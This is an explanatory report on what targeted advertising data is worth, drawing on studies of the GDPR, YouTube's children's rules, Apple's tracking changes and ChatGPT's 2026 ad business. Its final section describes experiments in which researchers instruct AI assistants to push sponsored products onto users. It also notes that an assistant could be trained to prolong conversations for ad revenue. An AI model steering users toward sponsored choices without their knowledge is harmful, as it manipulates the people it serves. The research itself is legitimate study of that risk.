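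Meta's warnings suggest that it values the data highly, but they are weak evidence of how highly. Companies have to tell investors about risks that may never materialize, and Meta was negotiating with the Commission at the time, so it had a reason to stress the cost. Its total European revenue doesn't show how much the data is worth, because that revenue also depends on the economy, the number of users and how many ads Meta shows them. Even the revenue from people who chose less personalized ads would need careful interpretation, because they chose the option themselves and the unskippable format could raise or lower what advertisers pay. The subscription fee doesn't measure the targeting premium because it replaces all of a user's ad revenue, including what Meta would earn from untargeted ads.

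### Children's videos on YouTube

Advertisers could still track many Europeans under the GDPR, but the rules for children's videos on YouTube left them no audience they could track. In September 2019, Google settled claims by US authorities that YouTube had collected children's data without their parents' consent. From January 2020, YouTube stopped showing behaviorally targeted ads on any video made for children, whoever was watching.

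Kircher and colleagues report that the supply of children's videos then fell considerably, citing an earlier study by Kircher and Foerderer. They see the same pattern in other research on children's privacy rules, including *COPPAcalypse?*, a study of the YouTube settlement. European news sites, by contrast, kept publishing.

Kircher and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of trackable viewers or substitute technology, and add that children's video makers had few ways to earn money besides ads. Unlike a newspaper, which can sell subscriptions, a small channel that reviews toys mostly depends on what YouTube pays it.

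YouTube also switched off comments and several other features on children's videos, which may have made the videos harder to find and less rewarding to produce. Creators faced possible penalties for mislabeling their videos. They could also switch to making videos for older viewers, which would reduce the number of children's videos without reducing the total. The settlement shows that a sudden loss of targeting can be serious for people who live on ad revenue, but the fall in supply doesn't measure how much value each ad lost.

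The ban was also only partial for advertisers. A toy company that could no longer target the viewers of children's videos could still target their parents on Facebook or on YouTube's other videos. The children's channels were therefore competing for ad budgets with sites and channels that still had tracking. If no company could track people, toy makers would have fewer alternatives, and ads on children's videos might hold their price better.

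Europe's partial restrictions therefore seem to have reduced revenue by only a few percent to perhaps a tenth on average, largely because most users stayed trackable. These results are no reason to expect such a small loss if all of a publisher's users became untrackable. The children's rules come closer to that situation, but only for a narrow group of channels with little else to sell. A company that gives up tracking while its rivals continue is in much the same position as those channels. NPO reported the opposite outcome, but it had public funding, valuable programs and few trackable visitors left to lose.

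## Natural experiments from Apple's privacy changes

Many websites ignored Europe's privacy laws, but they could not ignore two changes Apple made to the iPhone's software. In September 2020, Apple blocked third-party cookies in every iPhone browser, which affected ads on websites. In April 2021, it introduced App Tracking Transparency (ATT), the permission prompt for tracking in apps. Researchers have followed the effects for one to four years, long enough to see how companies tried to recover lost revenue.

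### The cookie block of 2020

Every browser on an iPhone, including Google's Chrome, ran on Apple's browser engine, so they all began blocking third-party cookies when the engine did, on 16 September 2020. Kircher and colleagues found that the share of iPhone ads with a Google tracking cookie soon fell almost to zero.

The data came from a company that manages advertising for thousands of websites with mostly American readers. The company supplied 100,000 randomly chosen ad showings for the second Monday of each month from January 2020 through September 2021, or 2.1 million in total.

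The researchers' estimate of a 1.2% loss for the average website, measured against Android phones, understates what publishers as a group lost at first. It gives a small blog the same weight as a popular site, although popular sites lost more, and it averages over the whole year after the block, including months when the loss had faded. In the sample as a whole, iPhone ads usually sold for more than Android ads before the block, then for less until about June 2021, when the two prices became roughly equal. Kircher and colleagues describe this as a recovery to the earlier level, but iPhone ads don't clearly seem to have returned to selling for more than Android ads.

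The 3.7% rise in desktop prices is relative to prices for Mac owners who used Safari, few of whom had a usable cookie even before the block. The rise had faded by the middle of 2021. Kircher and colleagues weight the iPhone and desktop effects by each group's share of the sample and get a net change of −0.2% (55% × −1.2% + 13% × 3.7%). But this calculation uses the effects on average websites, so it gives too little weight to the larger losses at popular ones. The desktop estimate also uses only 675 monthly averages, compared with 7,960 for phones.

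All of these are prices per ad sold, so they don't measure whether more slots went unsold. There is some sign that demand stayed weak. Four ad networks that pay very little, and tend to buy slots nobody else wants, bought a larger share of iPhone ads after the block and still did a year later. So a publisher whose prices recovered could still have earned less in total.

These websites may also have lost less than most websites would. They were mostly blogs with a clear subject, such as food or parenting, and Kircher and colleagues expect news sites to lose more. Apple had tightened Safari's cookie rules several times before 2020, and cookies there could expire after seven days, so the cookies that iPhones lost that September were probably already less valuable.

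### How many people refused tracking in apps

Before ATT, an app could read an iPhone's advertising identifier unless the owner had changed a setting. Now each app that wants it must show a prompt with Apple's standard wording, and one of the two buttons reads "Ask App Not to Track." A company can still recognize the same person across its own apps by using a separate identifier that Apple provides.

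*Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) measured how much tracking this stopped, using records from an ad-buying platform that covered about 30 billion ad slots a day. In the US, the share of slots on Apple devices that came with an identifier fell from 73% in April 2021 to 18% in the following autumn and winter. An app has to meet several conditions to get the identifier, and the table shows how many of 100 American ad slots were left after each one on 31 March 2022.

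| Hurdle | Slots remaining |
|---|---|
| The user is an adult | 93 |
| The user's phone lets apps ask | 50 |
| The app asks | 47 |
| The user agrees | 17 |

The largest loss comes from people who have set their phone to refuse all tracking requests, so most apps never get to ask them. Before ATT, people had to find a setting to refuse tracking, and only about a fifth of adults had done so. On Android phones, where tracking stayed on by default, about 94% of slots were trackable both before and after ATT. Differences between iPhone and Android buyers may explain some of the gap between the two systems, but they don't explain the sudden change on iPhones in April 2021. The new default evidently had a large effect.

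### Shops that relied on Meta

ATT also disrupted the sales reports that Meta's targeting depends on. Shops had sent these reports with the phone's identifier, which Meta used to match a purchase in a shop's app to an ad on Instagram.

*Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) compares campaigns that Meta optimized for purchases, which requires offsite data, with campaigns by the same advertisers that Meta optimized for clicks. After ATT, the click rate on purchase campaigns fell 37% relative to click campaigns, or about half a click per 100 showings from a starting rate of 1.4.

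Clicks are a useful measure even for purchase campaigns, because ATT disrupted Meta's count of sales but not its count of clicks. The cost of each recorded sale rose by about 50%, partly because Meta could no longer record some of the sales that still happened.

Advertisers largely stuck with purchase campaigns anyway. These made up nearly 93% of Meta campaigns before ATT, and the researchers found almost no shift toward campaigns for clicks. Partial data on sales was presumably still better than none. The advertisers that depended most on Meta did move between four and five percentage points of their ad spending to Google, but no measurable amount to TikTok. UCLA Anderson Review's *Barred From Stalking Us Across the Internet, Returns for Some Advertisers Plummet* attributes Google's resilience to the many services where it can still track its own users, including Search, YouTube, Gmail and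 Maps.

To find out whether shops sold less, the researchers split online shops in half by how much of their revenue came from visitors from Facebook or Instagram. In the 2024 draft, revenue at the more dependent half fell by 39% relative to the other half over the 18 months after ATT. The published version of *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* gives a range of 8% to 40%, depending on the method, and finds that smaller firms bore most of the loss. According to the University of Hamburg Business School's *Apple's ATT leads to significant revenue losses for SMEs* (2025), the final study used sales data from 773 retailers and advertising data from a separate group of 1,221 firms.

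The top of that range is hard to explain by worse ads alone. In the draft's data, visits from Facebook and Instagram brought in 4% of revenue at the average shop and 1% at the median one. Most shops could have lost all those sales and kept more than 90% of their revenue. The records understate Meta's role because they credit a sale to the last site the customer came from. Someone who discovers a shop on Instagram and types in its address a week later doesn't count as a Meta customer. But shops that relied on Meta may also have struggled for unrelated reasons, such as the end of the pandemic boom in online shopping. Adjusting for the type of goods lowered the estimate only a little, to about a third, but that adjustment wouldn't account for differences between young and established brands selling the same goods.

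A smaller set of 222 shops gives better evidence that tracking was at least part of the cause. These shops could identify returning customers by email address or phone number, which ATT didn't affect. At the shops that depended most on Meta, orders from new customers fell by about 28% relative to the others, while orders from existing customers showed no clear change. Shops need targeted ads mainly to find new customers, so worse ads would produce this pattern.

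### What app publishers earned per ad

ATT can lower the price an app gets for showing ads bought through an outside network. In February 2022, Kraft and colleagues found that American ads with an identifier sold for 51% more than ads without one in the same app. Equivalently, ads without an identifier sold for 34% less.

They combined the price gap with the change in how many users were trackable. If an untrackable ad sells for $1.00, a trackable one sells for $1.51. On 1 April 2021, 74% of ads were trackable, which gives an average price of $1.38. A year later, 17% were trackable, which gives an average of $1.09, or 21% less. The same calculation for 19 countries gives falls ranging from 5% in Romania to 26% in Brazil, with an average of 15%.

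Kraft and colleagues calculated this fall rather than observing it. They had prices only for a single month after ATT, so they had to assume the price gap between trackable and untrackable users was the same before. If advertisers had moved money from untrackable iPhone users to trackable ones, the gap had widened and the real loss was less than 21%. If they had moved money out of iPhone apps altogether, the loss was greater. The second possibility fits what developers told the CMA, as reported by PPC Land (2026), that they had lost 25% to 30% or more. But developers had a reason to emphasize their losses, and one of the three researchers runs Kayzen, a company that buys mobile ads for advertisers.

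### Why so few apps closed or started charging

*Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2023; last revised June 2026) compared Apple's App Store with Google Play over the 18 months surrounding ATT. The number of apps in the App Store dipped but quickly rebounded, even though some developers might be expected to give up if ads in iPhone apps earned a fifth less. Users' ratings held up, and developers only slightly reduced their use of advertising software.

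The dip came mostly from new apps. Slides by Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (March 2026) show a sharp drop in new arrivals right after ATT and a recovery a few weeks later. Over the months after ATT, developers launched on average about 16% fewer apps than the comparison with Google Play would imply, which is slightly more than the researchers treat as trivial.

Developers might also have kept their apps going by charging for them. Reinhold Kesler, an economist at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, tested this in *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization* with data on more than 580,000 Apple apps. PPC Land reports that in the July 2026 revision, he found that ATT raised the share of apps with an upfront price by only 0.07 percentage points and the share with in-app purchases by 0.10 points. Kesler also checked user reviews for signs that developers had added more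 ads, and found little evidence of it.

Like the research on news sites after the GDPR, these studies provide little evidence about the targeting premium. Cheyre and colleagues had no data on what developers earned, and because keeping an app in the store costs very little, a developer could lose revenue and still leave it there.

### Meta's $10 billion

In February 2022 Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, told investors that Apple's changes would cost the company "on the order of $10 billion" that year (ITPro's *Meta says Apple's iOS privacy changes will cost it $10 billion* (2022)). The expected loss was nearly 9% of Meta's 2021 ad revenue, which Fortune (2022) put at about $115 billion.

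Meta didn't explain how it arrived at the number, so Kraft and colleagues tried to reproduce it. They multiplied Meta's revenue in each region by the share from mobile ads (90%), the share of Apple devices, and their own estimate of the fall in revenue per ad on those devices. For the US and Canada, this gives a loss of about 10% (90% × 54% × 20.6%). Europe has fewer iPhones, so the loss there is about 4%. The worldwide total came to $9.5 billion.

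The close match is weaker support than it seems. The calculation applies price gaps from other companies' apps to Facebook and Instagram, where Meta has much more data of its own. It also assumes that the price gap was the same before ATT. Meta's $10 billion figure is best treated as an informed estimate from an interested party, since the company was in a public dispute with Apple and had other problems to explain. AdExchanger (2022) attributed Meta's weak outlook partly to users' shift toward Reels, its short videos, which brought in money more slowly than the news feed.

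Meta's ad revenue later grew to $196.2 billion in 2025, about 70% more than in 2021, according to PPC Land (2026). In the last quarter of 2025, Meta showed 18% more ads than a year earlier and charged 6% more for each, so most of that quarter's growth came from showing more ads. PPC Land credits better AI systems for choosing ads and running campaigns. Growth continued in 2026, and Meta (2026) forecast total revenue of $61 billion to $64 billion for the third quarter.

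This growth shows that a platform with enough users and data of its own can lose a valuable outside source of data and keep growing. It doesn't show that the lost data was worthless. If ATT still costs Meta 8% of its potential ad revenue, the company would have earned about $213 billion in 2025 without it, instead of $196 billion, and either figure would look like a success.

Apple may have gained from the change. Kraft and colleagues cite figures that put Apple's advertising revenue at about $1.1 billion in 2020 and $4.7 billion in 2022, and they suggest that some advertisers moved their money to ads in the App Store. European competition authorities objected that the rules put other companies at a disadvantage. France fined Apple €150 million in March 2025, and Italy fined it about €98.6 million that December.

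### Substitutes for the lost data

Meta estimated some of the sales it could no longer see. In a simplified example, suppose 100,000 iPhone users see an ad, 18,000 of them allow tracking, and 90 of those 18,000 buy something. If the rest buy at the same rate, the ad led to about 500 total sales. Meta can correct for known differences between the two groups, and an advertiser can use the total to decide whether the campaign is worth its cost. But Meta still doesn't know which of the other 82,000 people bought something, so it has less data for choosing whom to show the next ad.

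Apple also offers a limited form of measurement, SKAdNetwork, through which it reports how a whole campaign performed, after a delay and without identifying anyone. Some advertisers went back to the older method of comparing changes in their total sales with changes in their spending on each kind of advertising, which requires no information about individuals.

Other companies built new identifiers. By October 2020, RampID, a substitute for cookies from the data company LiveRamp, worked on 25 of the platforms through which publishers sell ads. The Trade Desk, which buys ads for advertisers, was introducing another substitute, Unified ID 2.0. Some of these use a scrambled version of a person's email address, so they work only if a site or app can persuade people to provide it. Apple's rules forbid fingerprinting, but Kollnig and colleagues (2022), cited by Kraft and colleagues, found that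 many British apps could still collect enough information about a device to do it.

App developers seem to have responded by collecting more data themselves. Apple requires each app's App Store page to carry a label disclosing what data the developer collects. Among Kesler's apps that survived until 2025, the share reporting that they collect data linked to a person's identity rose from 10% to 24%. Some of that rise must come from better disclosure, because the labels were still new in 2021 and far more apps had them by 2025. A comparison within 2025 partly avoids this problem. That year, 25% of the older apps reported collecting identity-linked data, compared with 37% of the others, most of which had entered the store after ATT. The apps launched after ATT stood out mainly for collecting contact details such as names and email addresses. Newer apps may differ for other reasons, but developers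 who lost access to the phone's identifier would want email addresses to use instead.

### Two explanations for the recovery

The recovery in web ad prices on iPhones could mean that tracking was never worth much and advertisers took a few months to realize this, or that tracking was valuable and the industry replaced it.

Kircher and colleagues favor the explanation that new tracking replaced the old, and the timing supports them. In March 2021, Google began letting publishers use their own identifiers for readers in its ad auctions. By May, almost all iPhone ads in the sample were again free of restrictions on personalization, and their prices caught up with Android prices at about the same time. But Apple also introduced ATT in late April. If ATT pushed advertisers from iPhone apps to websites, iPhone web prices could have risen without any new tracking. A publisher's own identifier should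 also be worth less than a cookie that follows someone across the web, so it is unlikely to have made up for the whole loss.

The evidence from apps is clearer. Ten months after ATT, advertisers were still paying 51% more for American users with an identifier, and Laub, Miller and Skiera found a large gap in American apps as late as autumn 2023. Advertisers would have stopped paying extra if tracking were worth little or if other methods had fully replaced it, so tracking in apps seems to have been valuable and the substitutes only partly successful. The fall in clicks on Meta's purchase campaigns supports this, since it persisted even though Meta was working hard to limit the damage.

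The web recovery is harder to reconcile with the 2024 Chrome experiment, in which publishers lost about a third of their revenue on ads without cookies, even though substitutes had had several more years to develop. One possible reason is that advertisers in the Chrome experiment could easily switch to similar people who still had cookies, while advertisers who wanted to reach iPhone owners on their phones after Apple's block had no tracked alternative on the web. Many probably decided that untracked iPhone owners were still worth a good price. If so, the recovery came partly from advertisers accepting less information, and a permanent, market-wide loss of cookies would reduce publishers' revenue by less than the Chrome figure suggests.

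That would be only partly reassuring for privacy. Apple's rules limited the data companies get from one another, and app developers seem to have responded by asking people for more data directly. Neither of Apple's changes stops a company that runs an AI assistant from keeping a record of what its users say.

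## What AI assistants earn from advertising and which data they use

People type what they want into an AI assistant, so the company that runs it can choose ads for them without getting data from anyone else. OpenAI has sold ads in ChatGPT since February 2026, and most published figures on ad revenue from such conversations come from ChatGPT.

### From $100 million to $3 billion

ChatGPT showed its first ads on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), only logged-in American adults on the free plan or Go, the cheapest subscription, saw them. In May, OpenAI introduced a self-serve tool for buying ads and dropped a $50,000 minimum. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports tens of thousands of advertisers by 31 August. Ads reached 89 countries by October.

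OpenAI's revenue figures are annualized run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to twelve months.

| Date in 2026 | Annualized run rate | One week's revenue at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | $100 million | $2 million |
| 31 August | $1 billion | $19 million |
| Before the holiday season | $2 billion | $38 million |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion | $58 million |

The Next Web (2026) reported the first figure on 1 April, and *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a paper on sponsored recommendations, says ChatGPT reportedly reached it within six weeks. OpenAI's finance chief gave the last two figures at an industry event, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Shops spend unusually heavily on ads around Cyber Monday, so the $3 billion pace may not last.

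ChatGPT ads will earn much less than $3 billion in 2026. If the run rate rose in a straight line between these dates, they earned about $6 million up to late March, $240 million from then to the end of August, and $360 million from then to late November. Even if the Cyber Monday pace held until New Year, it would add about $290 million, for a total of roughly $900 million. That is less than 3% of the $35 billion in total revenue OpenAI has projected for the year.

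OpenAI was reportedly aiming for $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030 (*OpenAI launches Ads Manager for ChatGPT*, 2026). It will probably miss the first target by a wide margin, unless the target referred to annualized revenue at the end of the year. Growing from $3 billion to $100 billion in four years would require revenue to multiply by about 2.4 every year. In *Again, What About the AI Ads?*, Battelle (2026) questions whether OpenAI is still building the product those ads were meant for. OpenAI executives had told the *Financial Times* that chat was "dead" as ChatGPT's main interface, and the company was promoting a subscription product for office work.

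ChatGPT's ad revenue has grown so far mainly because OpenAI has sold more ads, rather than more expensive ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* describes a leaked sales document from late March that offered a CPM (price per thousand impressions) as low as $15. That was a quarter of the launch price, which must therefore have been about $60. Revenue has since risen about thirtyfold. Even if $15 was the typical price in March and prices have returned to $60, the increase would explain only a fourfold rise in revenue.

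### What one user is worth

OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. Dividing $3 billion by that number gives $2.50 per weekly user per year.

This figure understates what OpenAI earns per person who sees ads, because the 1.2 billion users include subscribers to ad-free plans, minors, and people in countries without ads. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* cites a report that 35 million people, or about 4% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, were on the Plus and Pro plans. Excluding that share raises the figure only to about $2.60. If half of all users couldn't see ads, it would be $5.

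Google earned about $295 billion from advertising in 2025, roughly a hundred times ChatGPT's highest annualized ad revenue. Google doesn't publish a count of all its users, but if there are 4 billion, it earned about $74 from each, including money it passed on to other websites. With its current number of users, ChatGPT would need to earn $83 from each to reach the $100 billion target.

Subscriptions also bring in far more per person than ads. Go costs $8 a month in the US, or $96 a year, which is 38 times the average ad revenue per person. Go subscribers also see ads. If about 31 million people, or 2.6% of weekly users, paid the US price for a year, they would bring in as much as the entire ad business at its Cyber Monday pace. For now, persuading a few more free users to subscribe may be worth as much to OpenAI as a large improvement in ad targeting.

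There seems to be plenty of room for more ads. *CHO-Bench* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) draws on a collection by Lurie and colleagues, who recorded 3,602 ads across 127,801 American ChatGPT conversations, or about three ads per 100 conversations. At a CPM of $15, 100 conversations would earn about 4 cents, so a user would need 16 conversations a day to bring in $2.50 a year. Few people talk to ChatGPT that much, so the ads that produced the $3 billion pace were presumably more frequent, more expensive or both. The conversations in the collection may also differ from those of ordinary users.

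### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI described its ad system on 21 October 2026 in an engineering post, *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*. The steps below follow EconoTimes' summary, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Suppose someone planning a week of walking in Scotland asks for waterproof boots, then adds that they have wide feet and can spend $150.

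1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.
2. It looks for ads whose embeddings are close to those of the conversation. An approximate index lets it do this quickly, without comparing the conversation with every ad.
3. A language model trained for the task reads the conversation and nominates candidates. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, notes that it interprets intent across several turns, so it can connect the wide feet in one message to the boots in another.
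4. Other software checks each candidate's eligibility, its relevance and how likely people are to engage with it. It also applies the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, keeps campaigns within budget, and removes duplicates.
5. An auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays. The language model doesn't set the price.
6. A final check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Otherwise a different model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below ChatGPT's answer.

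ChatGPT's ad system runs on separate models and code from the system that writes the answers, and OpenAI says that ads don't influence answers. The separation makes it harder for an advertiser's bid to change what ChatGPT recommends. Commercial influence is still possible, because OpenAI trains both systems and could in principle train the answering model to keep people talking or to bring up subjects that bring in ad revenue. OpenAI says it optimizes answers for what is most helpful.

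Ads are also becoming more conversational. In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let someone who clicks an ad chat with an agent that a business pays for (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). The answer above the ad stays independent, but the user can go straight from it to a conversation with a seller.

### Why better data may not raise the price

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, calls the ad auction a relevance-weighted, second-price auction and suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. In the usual version of such an auction, each ad's score is its bid multiplied by the chance of a click. The highest score wins, and the winner pays just enough per click to stay ahead of the runner-up. OpenAI's formula may differ in its details.

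Suppose a boot shop bids $4 per click and its ad has a 1% chance of being clicked, which gives it a score of 4 cents per showing. A clothing chain bids $5, but its ad has only a 0.5% chance, for a score of 2.5 cents. The boot shop wins and pays $2.50 if the user clicks. Since users click 1% of the time, OpenAI expects to earn 2.5 cents per showing, which equals the clothing chain's score.

Suppose ChatGPT's memory shows that this person likes the shop's brand, which doubles the chance that they will click on the shop's ad. The price per click halves to $1.25, and OpenAI still expects to earn 2.5 cents. If the memory shows instead that the person often buys outdoor gear, the chance of a click might double for both advertisers. The price per click stays at $2.50, and OpenAI expects to earn 5 cents.

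| What memory adds | Shop's chance of a click | Chain's chance of a click | Price per click | OpenAI's expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 0.5% | $2.50 | 2.5 cents |
| Likes the shop's brand | 2% | 0.5% | $1.25 | 2.5 cents |
| Often buys outdoor gear | 2% | 1% | $2.50 | 5 cents |

The thin-market problem applies here too. Unless the reserve price is well chosen, OpenAI earns more from an ad slot by using a record of someone's past only if that record raises the second-highest score.

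ChatGPT still seems to have too few advertisers for some of its ad space. In November 2026, OpenAI brought in two ad intermediaries because it had space it couldn't fill (The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*). It has also tested placements that show several advertisers at once (MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*), which need even more bidders to keep the price up. More advertisers could make the same data worth more.

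OpenAI avoids one drawback of detailed targeting, which is that advertisers can pick out the best users. It uses the data itself to choose among ads and never shows advertisers the conversation.

Advertisers can still describe whom they want to reach by writing "context hints", which are ordinary-language descriptions of what they sell, who might need it and when. Zhang and colleagues tested such hints with their own ranking systems and found that the hints moved an ad up by an average of 0.6 to 1.2 places. OpenAI's ranking may respond differently, but the result suggests that advertisers can improve their matches without any record of the user's past.

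### Which data OpenAI uses

From the first day, OpenAI used both contextual and first-party data to choose ads. It added offsite data within three months.

| Data | Kind | In use since | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Contextual | February 2026 | Opt out of ads altogether |
| Past chats and memory | First-party | February 2026 | Turn off their use for ads |
| Ads the user clicked or hid | First-party | February 2026 | Delete the record or turn off personalization |
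| Sales and sign-ups that advertisers report | Offsite | Early May 2026 at the latest | Block the pixel, which stops only some reports |
| Custom audiences | Usually offsite | August 2026 at the latest | Opt out of ads altogether |

Free users can opt out of ads in ChatGPT by accepting fewer messages a day, and others can avoid them by paying for Plus, which costs $20 a month in the US. Users who turn off only personalization still see ads, which OpenAI chooses based on the current conversation. Intelligibberish's *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026) notes that personalization was on by default at launch. The iPhone permission prompt showed how much a default can matter, although OpenAI says its use of broader history also depends on the country.

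*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of memory in ChatGPT, found that the system initiates most memory updates without the user asking. People may therefore leave memory on without knowing what it contains.

Advertisers report sales to OpenAI in two ways. The pixel is code on the advertiser's website that notifies OpenAI when a visitor places an order, starts a subscription or leaves contact details. It runs in the visitor's browser, so blocking software can stop it. With the Conversions API, the advertiser's computers send these reports directly to OpenAI, and the visitor cannot block them from the browser. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) described both on 5 May as recently launched. In October OpenAI made it easier to send sales records from systems that shops already use, including LiveRamp, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

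Advertisers use custom audiences to choose whom to reach, rather than only to count sales. On other platforms, a shop typically uploads its customers' email addresses, and the platform finds the matching accounts. ChatGPT shows ads to logged-in users, so OpenAI is well placed to do the same. In February it promised guardrails against narrow targeting, and it could keep that promise while offering custom audiences by setting a minimum audience size.

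OpenAI added these features in an order that fits the earlier evidence that recognizing a person and measuring sales are worth more than a long browsing history. OpenAI said better measurement was among the features advertisers had requested most. By August, advertisers in most campaigns paid by the click or had OpenAI look for people likely to take a further action, such as buying. The order is only weak evidence of value, though, because OpenAI already had the chat histories and could use them at launch without building anything on advertisers' websites.

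OpenAI has kept some of its limits on where ads can appear and loosened others. It excluded health, mental health and politics in February, and in October it said it still kept ads out of sensitive conversations. Image generation had no ads at launch, but it was the first place OpenAI planned to test its new visual ads in October.

### What other companies do

In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use what people say to its assistant, Meta AI, to choose ads and posts on Facebook and Instagram. Users could opt out only by not using the assistant. The policy initially left out the EU, the UK and South Korea, and Meta said it wouldn't use conversations about subjects such as health, religion and politics. Meta can therefore profit from someone's conversations without showing ads in them. Thousands of advertisers already bid for space in its feeds, so a new fact about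 a user is more likely to interest at least two of them.

Google began showing ads on desktop computers in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, in May 2025, and had extended them to eleven more countries by December. But in January 2026 it said it had no current plans for ads in the app for Gemini, its assistant (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). One Google executive argued that trust in an assistant is personal in a way that trust in search isn't, according to Search Engine Journal. Google can also wait to put ads in Gemini because Search already earns money from many of the requests that people might otherwise bring to the assistant.

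Microsoft sells ads in Copilot and keeps them separate from the answer, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), which compared the companies' official positions in May. xAI has described something closer to a sponsored recommendation. In August 2025, its founder, Elon Musk, told advertisers they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from its assistant, Grok.

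Amazon sells ads inside its own shopping assistant and has also become a customer and partner of OpenAI. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Amazon Owns the Buyer, OpenAI Owns the Moment* that Amazon barred ChatGPT from reading its product catalog while buying more ads in ChatGPT than any other retailer. In September 2026, Amazon began letting selected American advertisers extend their Amazon campaigns into ChatGPT, and Delta Vacations was among the first (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon Ads gains a ChatGPT ad surface as Delta Vacations tests first*). Amazon has data on what people buy, which ChatGPT mostly lacks, but OpenAI still decides which ad appears.

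Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, began testing sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024. By early 2026 its executives said they were moving away from ads because ads could make people doubt the answers. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, had said in April 2025 that the company was building a web browser partly to learn about people outside its app, since many of their questions were about work and revealed little about what they bought. If that is typical of AI assistants, conversation histories may be less valuable to advertisers than one would expect from how personal they are.

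Anthropic has promised to keep ads out of Claude. Its pledge rules out sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements that the user didn't ask for. This removes the most direct reason to collect data for ad targeting. Anthropic still depends on people and businesses that pay for Claude, so it gains when users like the product enough to keep paying. Anthropic could also change its pledge. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising a last resort in 2024, and ads appeared in ChatGPT less than two years later.

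### Search or feed

What the user is doing determines whether research on search engines or on social media feeds is the better guide to an assistant. Someone who asks an assistant for wide waterproof boots under $150 has said what they want, as people do in a search engine. Meta has to use past behavior to infer what someone scrolling through Instagram wants.

OpenAI stresses that ChatGPT resembles search, and most campaigns now bid for clicks or results, as search campaigns do. OpenAI also says people explain their goals, priorities and constraints, which gives advertisers more to work with than a few search terms. It has an interest in saying so, but Digiday made the same observation and added that people come to ChatGPT to get something done rather than to browse. The closest evidence for requests like these is Google's test on Search, which found a small loss but left people's search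 histories in place.

Advertisers have had mixed results. OpenAI cites WeightWatchers, whose cost per customer on ChatGPT was 15.3% lower than its average for search ads. But OpenAI chose which successes to publish, and the figure counts sales credited to an ad, some of which would have happened anyway. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) described a case in which ads got clicks at a reasonable rate, but the results after the click were disappointing.

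Many ads also address needs the user never mentioned. When someone asked "How can I build muscle?", ChatGPT showed ads for workout services, fitness equipment and the meal-kit company HelloFresh. The user hadn't asked about meals, but ChatGPT's answer discussed protein, and HelloFresh sells high-protein dinners. HelloFresh ads also appeared beside questions about recipes and nutrition. These ads are less like search ads than like ads in a fitness magazine. Laub and colleagues found that tracking added almost nothing in single-theme publications of that kind.

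Other conversations don't suggest a product. An advertiser learns very little from a request to shorten an email or fix a spreadsheet, so any relevant ad would have to be based on the person's history, as it is in a feed. History could be worth the most in these conversations, because it would let OpenAI sell ad space that is now empty.

Comparisons of ad prices would miss much of that gain. Suppose 100 conversations produce three ads that earn 1.5 cents each, or 4.5 cents in total. If personal history raises the price of those ads by 10%, revenue rises to about 5 cents. If it also lets OpenAI sell three more ads in conversations that previously had none, even at half the original price, revenue reaches 7.2 cents, 60% more than without history. The extra ads might annoy people, though. OpenAI said in March that ads hadn't affected its measures of trust and that few people dismissed them,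 but at the time only Americans saw the ads and the business was a thirtieth of its present size.

Advertisers pay mostly for clicks and sales, so today's revenue probably comes disproportionately from people who are close to buying something. The evidence from search should therefore be a better guide to what OpenAI gains from personal history now than to what it would gain with a $100 billion ad business. A business of that size would need to earn money from many conversations in which nobody is shopping.

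## Experiments on persuasion by AI assistants

OpenAI says it keeps advertisers out of ChatGPT's answers, so its revenue doesn't show how much an assistant could sell by arguing for a product in its answers. Researchers have studied this by instructing assistants to promote certain products and counting how many people chose them.

An assistant can try to persuade a user without personalizing its message. For example, it can praise one pair of boots and dwell on the faults of the others without knowing anything about the user. If it remembers that the user has weak ankles and points out that the boots support them, it is also personalizing. A company has little reason to collect more data if its assistant only persuades, but it may have a strong reason if the assistant also personalizes.

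### Five ways to promote a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Software showed them titles and randomly marked a fifth of these as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest. Someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The researchers compared five groups of about 400 people.

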